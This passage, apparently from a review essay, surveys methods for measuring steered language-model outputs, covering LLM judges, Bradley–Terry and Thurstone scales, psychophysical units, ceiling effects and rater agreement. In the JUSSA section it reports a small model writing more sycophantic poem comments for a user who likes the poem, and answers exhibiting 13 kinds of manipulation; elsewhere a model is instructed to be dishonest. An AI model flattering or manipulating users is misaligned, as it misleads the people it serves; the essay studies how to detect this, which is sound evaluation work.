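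Steering needs different anchors for every concept, since a text about the sea can't serve as a reference point for emojis. Qiu and colleagues' work suggests a way to produce them. They had an LLM rewrite each paper's abstract in 30 styles, from cautious to visionary, without changing the methods or results, and compared the original with all 30. Comparisons with eight randomly chosen styles gave almost the same ranking of papers as the full set, with a correlation above 0.89. For the bread request, a model could write eight recipes, each with more sea content than the last. Such anchors would also make an output's position easier to interpret, because a reader could understand "above the recipe with one clear sea image" without seeing the other outputs it was compared with.

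Neither remedy helps if the judge is unreliable. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, combine several LLM judges and estimate how far to trust each one. They give judge k a number d_k that shrinks or stretches all the distances:

P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)/d_k)

A judge with d = 1 would choose the medium recipe over the low one 75 per cent of the time, and a less decisive judge with d = 3 would do so only 59 per cent of the time. The method estimates positions and d values together from the judges' probabilities, with no human labels. A judge whose choices often conflict with one another gets a large d and has little influence.

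Qian and colleagues tried this with eight small open models on a set of news summaries, ranked separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The average correlation with human rankings was 0.45 when they averaged the judges' win probabilities, 0.494 with a Bradley–Terry model that weighted all judges equally, and 0.505 when the model used estimates of each judge's reliability. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. Weighting by reliability was therefore barely more accurate than using the best judge, but it didn't require the researchers to know which judge was best.

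The method needs access to the judges' token probabilities, and it measures their consistency rather than their accuracy. If most of the judges consistently prefer longer texts, the final scale will be biased toward them.

### Direct scores beside Bradley–Terry scales

If the case for comparing is right, scales built from comparisons should be more accurate than direct ratings. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, using three sets of political texts: 334 survey answers about immigration, judged for fear; 935 campaign advertisements, judged for negativity; and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, judged for grandstanding. People had already compared a sample of between 1 and 11 per cent of the possible pairs in each set, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices supplied the reference scale.

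Five open models then scored each text directly from 1 to 9, and Licht and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. The models also compared the same pairs that people had judged, and Licht and colleagues swapped the order and labels of the texts to cancel position effects.

Comparisons did beat plain ratings, where the researcher reads off only the most likely number. Those ratings bunched on a few values. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. But the probability-weighted ratings did as well as the comparisons or better. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-72B, with five worked examples in the prompt:

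| Texts | Rank correlation, ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Error, ratings | Error, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration fear | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Ad negativity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The error is the typical distance from the reference position on a scale from 0 to 1. Licht and colleagues conclude that ratings work better and cost less. This is right for ordering texts, but the results for distances are more mixed. Comparisons had the smaller error on two of the three sets, and this was also true on those two sets for the smaller Qwen models and the smaller Llama. Some of that advantage may come from the reference, which is itself a Bradley–Terry scale and so probably spaces texts in a similar way.

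Weighting by probabilities does little to spread out the scores of a judge that is almost certain of every rating. Llama-3.3-70B's weighted scores for the advertisements still bunched at the ends of the scale. They correlated with the reference at 0.90, nearly as well as Qwen's, but their error was 0.25.

A reference scale built from sparse human comparisons can also contain many mistakes. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of survey answers that Qwen's ratings and the human scale put in opposite orders. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, compared the pairs without knowing which method had favoured which text. By majority vote, they sided with the ratings on 41 pairs and with the human scale on one, while the other 18 had no clear winner. Some of the ratings' apparent errors were therefore probably not errors.

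Comparisons were most useful as training data. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a model far smaller than the prompted ones, to score texts so that the difference between two scores predicted the human choice. With 2,000 pairs, it reached rank correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, compared with 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompted ratings. Once trained, the model scores one text at a time without further comparisons.

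For steering, this makes probability-weighted ratings the sensible default when the judge's probabilities are available. Pairwise comparisons seem more worthwhile when those probabilities are unavailable, or when the texts are nearly alike, as outputs at neighbouring steering strengths often are. Whether comparisons work better for nearly alike texts is still an open question, because the political texts differed in content as well as in degree.

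### Rating one text with another in view

A judge can also rate a text while looking at an alternative. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called JUSSA, which helps the judge by adding an answer from the same model, steered with a vector trained on a single example to make its answers more honest. The judge sees the ordinary and steered answers side by side and rates both, but only the rating of the ordinary answer counts.

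They tested it on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The small model Gemma-2-2B commented on 300 poems twice, once after a request to answer objectively and once after the user had said "I really like the poem". GPT-4.1-nano then rated the comments for sycophancy from 1 to 10. The comment written for the admirer should score higher:

| What the judge saw | Admirer's comment higher | Tie | Admirer's comment lower |
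|---|---|---|---|
| One comment alone | 42.3% | 57.0% | 1.0% |
| One comment and its steered alternative | 76.7% | 20.7% | 2.7% |
| Both comments together | 88.7% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

The judge that saw one comment at a time was rarely wrong, but it usually gave both comments the same score. Counting a tie as half right, its accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for JUSSA and 89 per cent for direct comparison. A steered alternative therefore gave nearly all the benefit of direct comparison. Accuracy here means only that the scores matched the prompts, since no person checked whether each comment was more sycophantic.

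In a second test, with 520 questions covering 13 kinds of manipulation, JUSSA again raised the scores of manipulative answers more than those of ordinary ones, although the steering vector came from an example of just one kind, false credentials. Because it raised both, a score of 4 given beside an alternative doesn't mean the same as a 4 given alone. The method also depends on how well the steering works.

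Researchers who evaluate steering could easily use the format, because they always have an unsteered answer to the same request. A judge who can see the unsteered bread recipe might notice that "sea salt" is a change, and a small one.

### Why "which is better overall?" is the wrong question

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used pairwise comparisons to check their absolute ratings in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. An LLM judge rated the target trait and coherence separately from 0 to 100. In a tournament between steering strengths, the same judge then chose the better of two answers, considering both the trait and coherence. The resulting Bradley–Terry ranking closely followed the order of the trait ratings, which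 Herbster and colleagues take as confirmation that their results don't depend on the evaluation protocol.

The agreement is some evidence that the steering strengths are in the right order, though both rankings come from one judge. It doesn't show how much coherence the judge would give up for more compassion, which can decide a close comparison. At its chosen strength, their simplest steering method scored 78 for compassion and 87 for coherence, while one of their selective methods scored 71 and 95. If the two qualities count equally, the selective method has the higher average, 83 to 82.5. If compassion counts double, the simple method has the higher average, 81 to 79. A judge has to weight the two qualities somehow to pick the better answer, but it outputs only a single letter, and its weighting could change from one pair to the next.

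Two judges who weigh the sea and the recipe differently could rank the bread outputs differently overall, even if they see the same amount of sea in each text. Their disagreement would then look like noise.

Asking about each quality separately keeps such differences visible. *ProReviewer* (2026) compares systems that write scientific peer reviews and fits a separate Bradley–Terry scale for each of four qualities. The system DeepReview ties for second out of seven on how actionable its reviews are but ranks sixth on how well it grounds them in evidence, and a single overall scale would have placed it somewhere in between.

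Asking about the concept, the instruction and fluency separately triples the number of comparisons. It also produces three scales, each with its own unit and arbitrary zero, so there is no fixed way to convert a logit on the concept scale into logits on the fluency scale.

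## Psychophysical scaling of text attributes

Anyone who tunes steering needs to know when increasing the strength further stops being worthwhile. Suppose raising the strength from 2 to 4 lifts the average concept rating by 0.5, and raising it from 4 to 6 lifts it by another 0.25. We can conclude that the second increase had half the effect of the first only if the steps between grades are equal. A Bradley–Terry scale has equal units, but few readers could tell whether a gain of 0.8 logits is large or small.

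Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, has a unit with a plainer meaning, the smallest difference that judges can detect. "Half the added effect" then means half as many detectable steps. The unit is defined the same way for every attribute, so a researcher could report that stronger steering added two steps of sea imagery to a recipe and reduced its fluency by four. The steps needn't matter equally, though. A cook may care more about losing one step of clarity than about gaining three of sea imagery.

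### From win rates to noticeable differences

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples twice may prefer a different one each time. He inferred that a sample doesn't always make the same impression, and he spaced his scale so that the impressions of each sample form a bell curve around their average. If s is the average impression of an output and σ is the spread of its impressions, the distance between outputs i and j is

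s_i − s_j = z_ij × √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2rσ_iσ_j)

Here z_ij is the share of comparisons that i wins, converted to standard deviations of a bell curve (0 for 50 per cent, 0.67 for 75 and 1.28 for 90), and r is the correlation between the two impressions within a comparison. The equation has too many unknowns to solve as it stands, so Thurstone listed five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Researchers mostly use the simplest, Case V, in which every output has the same spread and the impressions vary independently:

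s_i − s_j = z_ij × σ√2

In the invented bread comparison, the medium-strength recipe beat the low-strength one for the amount of sea in 75 of 100 comparisons, and the high-strength text beat the medium one in 90. The distances depend on the unit:

| Comparison | Wins | Unit: σ√2 | Unit: σ | Unit: noticeable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium against low | 75 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| High against medium | 90 | 1.28 | 1.81 | 1.90 |
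| High against low | 97, predicted | 1.96 | 2.77 | 2.90 |

The last column uses the just noticeable difference as its unit. By convention, this is the distance at which one output wins 75 per cent of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. Two such steps correspond to a win rate of 91 per cent. The predictions are very close to those of the Bradley–Terry model, which predicted that high would beat low 96 per cent of the time, so choosing a unit that readers understand matters much more than choosing between the two models.

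The term "just noticeable difference" can be misleading when the scale measures quality. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, give the example of two copies of a photograph, one blurred and one noisy. Anyone can tell them apart, but if people split evenly over which is closer to a perfect picture, the distance between them on the quality scale is zero. They therefore prefer the term "just objectionable difference". Similarly, a recipe whose dough rolls like a swell is obviously different from one that tells the cook to knead in time with the gulls, but the two may be equally about the sea.

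A hundred judgements per pair gives only rough estimates of these distances. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 noticeable differences for the first gap and from 1.4 to 2.4 for the second. The second gap is larger, but it could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3 times the first. A claim such as "half the added effect" therefore needs a lot of data, since estimating that ratio to within a fifth either way would take nearly 700 judgements per pair.

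Case V also breaks down if some texts divide readers more than others. Thurstone thought it safe to pool single judgements from many people only if the group isn't split by prejudices about particular features. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he imagined three specimens, A, B and C, where impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. People would prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time, and C to B just as often, but the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B.

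High-strength steering may well produce texts like C. Some readers will find "the sea the sea the sea" overwhelmingly about the sea, and others will find it about nothing. If σ is the spread of impressions for the medium recipe and the spread for the high-strength text is three times as large, a 90 per cent win rate puts the two texts 4.1σ apart, compared with 1.8σ if the spreads were equal.

### Judging differences and ratios

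Once all raters agree on which of two outputs has more of an attribute, the win rate can't measure how far apart the outputs are. Estimating that distance by adding up the distances between neighbouring steering strengths also accumulates their errors. For attributes that cover a wide range, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk suggest difference scaling, which Maloney and Yang introduced in 2003.

In difference scaling, the judge sees two pairs and chooses the pair whose members differ more. Maloney and Knoblauch (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling Visual Appearance*, describe the model behind it. Each text has a position ψ, and the judge chooses pair (k, l) over pair (i, j) if

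|ψ_k − ψ_l| − |ψ_i − ψ_j| + ε > 0

where ε is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The weakest text sits at 0 and the strongest at 1. A computer then finds the other positions, and the σ, that make the judge's actual choices most probable.

Suppose the low, medium and high bread outputs have scale values of 0, 0.4 and 1, and σ is 0.2. The gap from medium to high (0.6) exceeds the gap from low to medium (0.4) by one σ, so judges should call it larger 84 per cent of the time. Judges can disagree about which gap is larger even though they all rank the three texts in the same order. Difference scaling is therefore the most direct way to test whether a second dose of steering adds less than the first.

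Maloney and Knoblauch review a study that used ten black surfaces, ranging from matte to very glossy. Perceived gloss rose quickly at first, levelled off and then rose again, and the curve had a similar shape for most observers. A similar curve for steering would show researchers which increases in strength barely change how strongly readers perceive the attribute.

The method needs texts in a known order, usually at least ten, because nobody has systematically studied how well it works with fewer. Ten texts form 45 pairs and 990 pairs of pairs, of which a typical experiment uses 210. With images on a screen, this takes 5 to 15 minutes. With steered answers of 128 tokens, as in AxBench, a judge would have to read about 80,000 words. An LLM judge could do this easily, but a human would need several sessions. Knoblauch and Maloney's *MLDS* provides software for fitting the scale and testing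 whether it is self-consistent.

Stevens, whose types of scale determine which averages make sense, asked people to judge ratios directly. In his method, magnitude estimation, a judge gives a reference item any number and then gives every other item a number in proportion, so a sound that seems twice as loud gets twice the number. Researchers divide each judge's numbers by that judge's number for the reference item, then take the geometric mean of the results.

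Suppose three judges give the "sea salt" recipe 10, 50 and 100, and the medium-strength recipe 30, 100 and 600. They rate the medium-strength recipe 3, 2 and 6 times as high, and the geometric mean of these ratios is the cube root of 36, or about 3.3. An ordinary mean would give too much weight to ratios above 1. If one judge finds a text three times as sea-like as the reference and another finds it a third as sea-like, the two ratios should cancel out to give an average of 1. Their geometric mean is 1, but their ordinary mean is 1.67.

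Stevens found that perceived magnitude ψ usually follows a power of physical magnitude S:

ψ = kSⁿ

The exponent n in Stevens's power law depends on the sense involved. Stevens reported an exponent of 0.3 for loudness, which means that doubling the physical magnitude of a sound makes it seem 23 per cent louder. For the rate of a flashing light he reported 2.0, so doubling the rate quadruples the perceived rate. If steering followed such a law, its exponent would summarise how quickly extra strength loses its effect. Critics have objected that power functions can fit almost any steadily rising curve, and that Stevens's law may be an artefact of averaging over people.

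### Tests on sentences and generated text

Linguists have already tried using magnitude estimation to measure how acceptable a sentence sounds. Bard, Robertson and Sorace proposed this in 1996 because it lets people express finer distinctions than a seven-point scale allows. But acceptability has no physical magnitude to compare the numbers with, and neither does an attribute such as how much a recipe is about the sea.

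Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, filled this gap by counting how many word-order rules a German sentence breaks. He had 34 native speakers judge sentences that broke up to five, and fitted a power law with V as the number of violations:

acceptability = 2.21 − 1.21 × V^0.36

On this scale, the first violation lowers the score by 1.21 and the second by only 0.34 more. Someone tuning steering would want this kind of result. The curve correlated with the judgements at 0.81, compared with 0.70 for a straight line. But putting the verb in the wrong place was much worse than breaking either of the other two rules, and giving each rule its own weight raised the correlation to 0.89. Counting sea references in recipes would have the same problem, because a passing mention of "sea salt" contributes less than a description of dough rising like the tide.

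Weskott and Fanselow's *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* (2011) reports three experiments comparing magnitude estimation with seven-point ratings and yes-or-no judgements. All three methods were about equally informative, so magnitude estimation did not provide the extra detail hoped for, and it sometimes added variation unrelated to the sentences. Averaging partly explains this result, since even the mean of four yes-or-no answers can take five values. Magnitude estimation also lets people choose any number, so they can differ in how they use numbers.

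A more basic problem is that people may not be able to judge ratios at all. Weskott and Fanselow recount an experiment in which people adjusted the loudness of tones. Making a tone twice as loud and then three times as loud again should make it six times as loud, but the result was quieter than when people made the original tone five times as loud in one step. The order of the two adjustments made no difference, though, as a ratio scale requires. Jon Sprouse applied this order test to sentences in 2011, and acceptability judgements failed it. People probably wouldn't be any better at judging whether a recipe is "twice as much about the sea".

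Novikova, Dušek and Rieser introduced RankME in 2018 to evaluate generated text. Raters still give open-ended numbers, but they judge the outputs of several systems relative to one another. The ratings were more consistent than those from traditional methods. This consistency doesn't prove that a score of 200 means twice as much as a score of 100, but researchers don't need that if they only want to know which system is better.

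In best–worst scaling, the judge sees four texts and picks the one with the most of an attribute and the one with the least, without assigning any numbers. These two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two texts. Each text's score is the share of times judges picked it as having the most, minus the share of times they picked it as having the least. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared this method with a rating scale for the sentiment of English words and short phrases, and found best–worst scaling more reliable for the same number of annotations.

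Four short phrases are much easier to take in at once than four steered answers, so the advantage may shrink on longer texts. The scores are also vote counts, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that vote counts from pairwise comparisons usually rank items correctly but give inaccurate distances between them. Researchers who need distances can break the choices into pairs and fit a Thurstone scale.

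### How much steering before anyone notices

Sometimes the useful question is how hard a model has to be pushed before readers see the target at all. Researchers can show judges one output at a time, ask whether the sea is present, and fit a psychometric function, which gives the chance of a "yes" at each steering strength α:

P(yes) = g + (1 − g) × Φ((α − μ)/τ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and g is the share of unsteered recipes in which judges report the sea. The threshold μ is the strength at which the detection rate is halfway between g and 100 per cent, and a smaller τ makes the curve steeper. With g = 0.04, μ = 3 and τ = 1, judges would report the sea in 19 per cent of outputs at strength 2, 52 per cent at strength 3, 85 per cent at strength 4 and 98 per cent at strength 5.

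A second curve could record how often judges notice damage to fluency. If they start noticing the sea at strength 3 and the damage at strength 6, the ratio between the ends of the method's usable range is 2. For another method with thresholds of 60 and 90, the ratio is only 1.5. These ratios can be compared across methods whose strengths are on different scales, because multiplying all of a method's strengths by a constant doesn't change its ratio.

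A detection rate also depends on how willing the judge is to answer "yes". Suppose one judge reports the sea in 80 per cent of steered recipes and 10 per cent of unsteered ones, and another reports it in 95 and 32 per cent. The second looks more observant, but signal detection theory separates sensitivity, d′, from willingness:

d′ = z(share of "yes" on steered texts) − z(share of "yes" on unsteered texts)

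Both judges have the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.1), but the second says "yes" more readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) plots d′ and a separate measure of willingness against steering strength. In that paper, the "yes" and "no" answers are the steered model's own decisions about whether to act. It picks the strength that makes the model most willing to act while d′ stays within 25 per cent of its unsteered value. No strength met this condition for one model. Researchers could apply the same calculation to judges of steered text, or they could avoid the difference in readiness to say "yes" by showing each judge a steered and an unsteered recipe and asking which contains more of the sea.

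### Putting ratings and comparisons on one scale

Researchers don't have to choose between ratings and comparisons. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, fit a single scale of image quality to both at once. The comparisons follow Thurstone's Case V, with position q for each image. The ratings m are noisy measurements of the same positions, after a linear conversion:

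a × m + b = q + error, where the error has standard deviation a × c × σ

The numbers a and b convert rating points into noticeable differences. The number c measures how noisy the ratings are relative to the comparisons, and it was 1.5 for a set of compressed videos and 1.24 for a large set of distorted photographs. Rating a photograph also took longer than comparing a pair, at an average of 7.7 seconds versus 3.4. But on three of four other tasks with known answers, c was below 1 and ratings gave the smaller errors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore recommend running a pilot study to estimate c, then using ratings if it is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1.

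In this model, ratings can also place two groups of items on one scale when nobody has compared an item from one group with an item from the other. Comparisons alone can't do this. Steering research often produces such groups, because it's more natural to compare bread recipes with each other than to compare a sea-themed recipe with a sea-themed account of natural selection. The model treats ratings as continuous, though, so it suits a scale from 0 to 100 better than one with three grades.

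*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) uses a method that takes less work for three-dimensional images. Judges first rate every image on a four-point scale, then refine the order within each grade by comparing only the images that the ratings don't separate. The undistorted original anchors the scale. In steering, the unsteered answer could serve as the anchor, and the judge would need to compare only outputs with tied concept ratings.

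### What carries over to steered text

No published study seems to have measured steered texts in just-noticeable differences, fitted difference scales to them, or estimated the steering strength at which readers detect the target trait. Herbster and colleagues probably came closest with a tournament between steering strengths, but their judge weighed the trait and coherence together, and they used the resulting Bradley–Terry scores only to rank the strengths.

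In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the authors each judged 200 pairs of outputs, choosing separately which output expressed the target emotion more strongly and which was more fluent. Some pairs came from the same method at different strengths. The results are win rates, but a Thurstone scale could be fitted to judgements like these if each pair of strengths received enough of them.

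Other researchers have plotted curves against steering strength without asking readers to judge the text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tracks how strongly a model prefers the target answer at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) measures how often steering moves a sentence's internal representation closer to its implied meaning than to its literal one. Both curves look like psychometric functions, but they describe the model's internal state, and a reader might not notice any change in the text.

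Steering strength, the horizontal axis of such a curve, has no common unit. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, note that the effect of a given strength depends heavily on how many layers they steer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) shows how this can produce a false discovery. Larger Qwen3 models seemed steadily easier to steer with raw coefficients and a simple measure of success, but the trend was no longer significant with a stricter measure and the same 24 concepts throughout.

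A simple change of unit does little harm, because it alters k in a power law but changes neither the exponent nor the ratio of two thresholds. A bigger problem is that the effect of steering doesn't always keep rising with strength. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that it rose and then fell, and in the human ratings that Diallo and colleagues collected at eight strengths, perceived joy peaked just before the highest strength. Power laws and ordinary psychometric functions can only rise, so they fit at most the first part of such a curve.

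The vertical axis may not be a single dimension either. Asking judges only about the sea avoids some of the circular preferences that arise when they weigh several qualities, but one judge may still count references to the sea while another considers how vividly the text evokes it. A check proposed by Thurstone would expose this by testing whether the distances between texts stay the same whichever text the researcher uses as the reference.

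A more basic problem is that LLM judges can be too consistent. Thurstone noted that a just noticeable difference exists only because people are inconsistent. A judge that always picks its most likely answer gives the same verdict on a pair every time (order effects aside), so its win rate for that pair is either 0 or 100 per cent, and we can't use it to estimate how far apart the two texts are.

Such a judge can still prefer the medium strength on 75 of 100 prompts, and the formula will convert that into one noticeable difference, but the variation now comes from the prompts. The medium strength might add much more about the sea than the low strength does in 75 answers and slightly less in the other 25, or it might add barely more in the 75. The distance is the same in both cases because it measures how consistently the medium strength wins, not by how much, so it is useful but isn't a perceptual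 unit.

Sampling the judge's answers from its probabilities restores some inconsistency, but the researcher's settings then determine the unit. Halving the sampling temperature squares the odds, so a judge that prefers the medium recipe 75 per cent of the time at temperature 1 prefers it 90 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5. This increases the distance between the same two recipes from one noticeable difference to 1.9. The unit also depends on the model. Licht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B put much more of its probability on its most likely rating than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did. If the larger model is also more confident in comparisons, a scale built from its probabilities will place the same texts further apart.

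For these reasons, the unit should be based on human judgments, even if a model does most of the rating. A few hundred human comparisons could establish how large a difference in how much a text features the sea must be for people to notice it. The joint model of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues could then convert an LLM judge's ratings of the other outputs into that unit. The conversion assumes a linear relationship between ratings and the comparison scale, which held well for most of the photographs they tested. It was least accurate for some of the most distorted photographs, which were lower on the comparison scale than their ratings implied.

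## Ceiling effects and lost distinctions

A recipe that compares its rising dough to the tide and a recipe that describes the whole kitchen as a harbour can both get a 2 for how strongly they evoke the sea. Supporters of pairwise comparison argue that ratings discard such differences and that a judge who sees both texts would recover them. Whether they are right depends partly on why the ratings tied. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, attribute ceiling effects to a scale that is too easy, so that a substantial proportion of people reach the maximum. But two outputs can also tie because the scale has too few steps, or because the judge uses only a few of them.

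Suppose a perfect instrument could measure the amount of sea in a recipe, in the units of a 0–100 scale but with no upper limit:

| Fault | True amounts | Ratings | Why they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ceiling | 110 and 130 | 100 and 100 | The scale ends at 100 |
| Too few steps | 40 and 60 | 1 and 1 | On a 0–2 scale, 1 covers everything from 33 to 67 |
| Unused steps | 73 and 77 | 75 and 75 | The judge gives only multiples of five |

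Adding more grades below 100 would not separate the first pair. Moving to a 0–100 scale would separate the second pair but not the third. Averaging over many answers also helps only in some cases. If one method's answers contain slightly more of the sea, slightly more of them will be rated 2 instead of 1, so the mean can show a difference that single ratings miss. When nearly all the answers from both methods get the top rating, the mean misses it too.

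### Judges that use few of their steps

LLM judges often leave many of the values on a fine scale unused. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges rate the same 15,406 chatbot answers using several rating formats. On a 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75 and nearly 100 per cent of their scores were multiples of five.

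Even 37 values overstates the resolution, because some of them hardly ever occur. Gondara and colleagues therefore worked from the probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same score:

effective levels = 1 / P(tie)

For one judge this probability was 0.143 on the 0–100 scale, the same as if the judge had used seven grades equally often. Across the three judges, the equivalent number of grades was 7 to 10 on the 0–100 scale and 3 to 4 on a 1–5 scale. The 0–100 scale therefore had about twenty times as many grades but only two to three times the resolution. Outputs still tied for the top score for a prompt in 40 to 47 per cent of cases on the 0–100 scale, compared with 60 to 66 per cent on the 1–5 scale and 77 to 78 per cent when the judge could only accept or reject.

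*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half points, and it gave each of the 15 essays used to compare graders either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem seems to be in converting an opinion into a number.

Some ceiling effects come from the judge rather than the texts. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10 and put most of them near 10, while two GPT-OSS models spread the same solutions across the scale. Trying another judge may therefore be the easiest remedy, although a wider spread is only useful if better texts get higher scores.

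The usual statistics can hide the problem. Suppose the true order of three outputs is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Kendall's τ-b, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is 0.82 out of 1 for this judge, although someone choosing at random between the two accepted outputs would pick A only half the time. τ-a, which counts the tied pair as no agreement, is 0.67. Gondara and colleagues found that the accept-or-reject format ranked first on τ-b for two of their three judges, but last on τ-a for two of the three.

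### A ceiling in a human study of steering

Xenos and colleagues found both a ceiling effect and bunched judge scores when they compared their LLM judge with human raters. They tested their own method, contrastive covariance steering, against three other steering methods (difference of means, PCA and Linear-AcT) and the unsteered model. In each of these five conditions, the model answered six requests for each of ten AxBench concepts, including fishing, islands and dog training. The LLM judge failed on four of the 300 answers, leaving 296.

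Xenos and colleagues left out concepts from code and mathematics so that raters could read the answers. They also left out punctuation and function words such as "the", because successful steering towards those looks the same as damaged text. Both exclusions are sensible, but they limit what the study can show about fluency because they remove some of the cases in which fluency is hardest to judge.

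Twenty-three people each rated 17 or 18 answers without knowing which method had produced them, and nobody saw two answers to the same request. They rated fluency before seeing the request or the concept. Two test items with known scores screened out careless raters. One was an answer that repeated the same sentence three times, which had to get a 0 for fluency. Each answer had 1.39 raters on average, and 202 of the 296 had only one.

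People gave 228 answers, or 77 per cent, the top score for fluency. The LLM judge gave 175 answers, or 59 per cent, a 1. The results for the three attributes were:

| Attribute | Rank correlation, people with LLM judge | Exact agreement among people | Gwet's AC2 among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.55 | 54.8% | 0.51 |
| Relevance to the request | 0.55 | 67.4% | 0.80 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 71.1% | 0.78 |

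People agreed with one another most often on fluency, yet fluency had by far the lowest correlation with the judge. Restricted range explains some of this. A correlation depends on how large the real differences are compared with the raters' errors, so it falls when the texts are nearly all alike, even if the raters are as careful as before. If r is the correlation over the full range, and k is the spread that remains as a fraction of the full spread, the new correlation is

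r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Halving the spread (k = 0.5) lowers a correlation of 0.6 to 0.35. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reports a real example, in which GPT-4o-mini rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. In a sample chosen to cover good and bad papers evenly, its ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the human reviewers' scores. Among all the submissions, where the standard deviation of the human scores was 1.16 instead of 2.16, the correlation was 0.20, compared with the 0.24 that the formula predicts.

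Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation for fluency to the judge's stricter standard, but strictness probably explains only part of it. People scored fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge on average, which implies that the judge gave a 2 to roughly 40 per cent of the answers. If people and the judge had agreed perfectly on which answers were more fluent and differed only in how strictly they scored, the correlation would have been about 0.5. Errors by single raters must explain some of the remaining gap, but people and the judge may also have disagreed about which answers were more fluent.

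For agreement among the human raters, Xenos and colleagues chose Gwet's AC2 because skewed ratings can make older measures look terrible. Cohen's kappa and the simplest version of Gwet's measure, AC1, share one formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Suppose two people rate 100 answers and each gives the top score to 80. Both give the top score to the same 66 answers and a lower score to the same 6, so they agree on 72. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so kappa is only 0.13. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so AC1 is 0.59. AC2 extends AC1 to ordered grades and counts near misses as partial agreement.

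*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review for radiologists, warns against using the benchmarks for kappa to interpret Gwet's values. These values can also be high when raters don't consistently identify the bad texts. In the example, the two raters each marked down 20 answers, but only 6 were the same. An AC2 of 0.78 for fluency mostly reflects agreement that most of the answers were fine.

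People and the LLM judge nevertheless ranked the five methods in the same order by composite score, the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Contrastive covariance steering scored 1.01 with both, while the runner-up, Linear-AcT, scored 0.50 with people and 0.66 with the judge. This large lead is good evidence for the order of the methods, but it reveals little about fluency. The winning method did better on the concept and somewhat worse on the other two attributes, where 35 to 65 per cent of its comparisons with other methods were ties. Xenos and colleagues calculated all these comparisons from the ratings and didn't ask raters which of two answers was more fluent. The study therefore shows that distinctions disappeared, but not whether direct comparison would have restored them.

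### Do comparisons recover what ratings lose?

The most direct test so far, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), used ordinary chatbot answers. It studied best-of-N selection, in which a system produces several answers to a prompt and a judge picks one. GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct values and gave both answers the same score in 66.5 per cent of pairs.

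Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, with ties allowed. It declared a tie in 3.9 per cent of them, whereas its ratings had tied in 59.8 per cent. In 3,662 pairs, the ratings had tied although the reference scores supplied with the data favoured one answer. On these pairs, GPT-5 chose a side 97.9 per cent of the time and was right in 78.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. It could evidently detect many differences that didn't show in its ratings, and its accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent on the smallest differences to 94.1 per cent on the largest.

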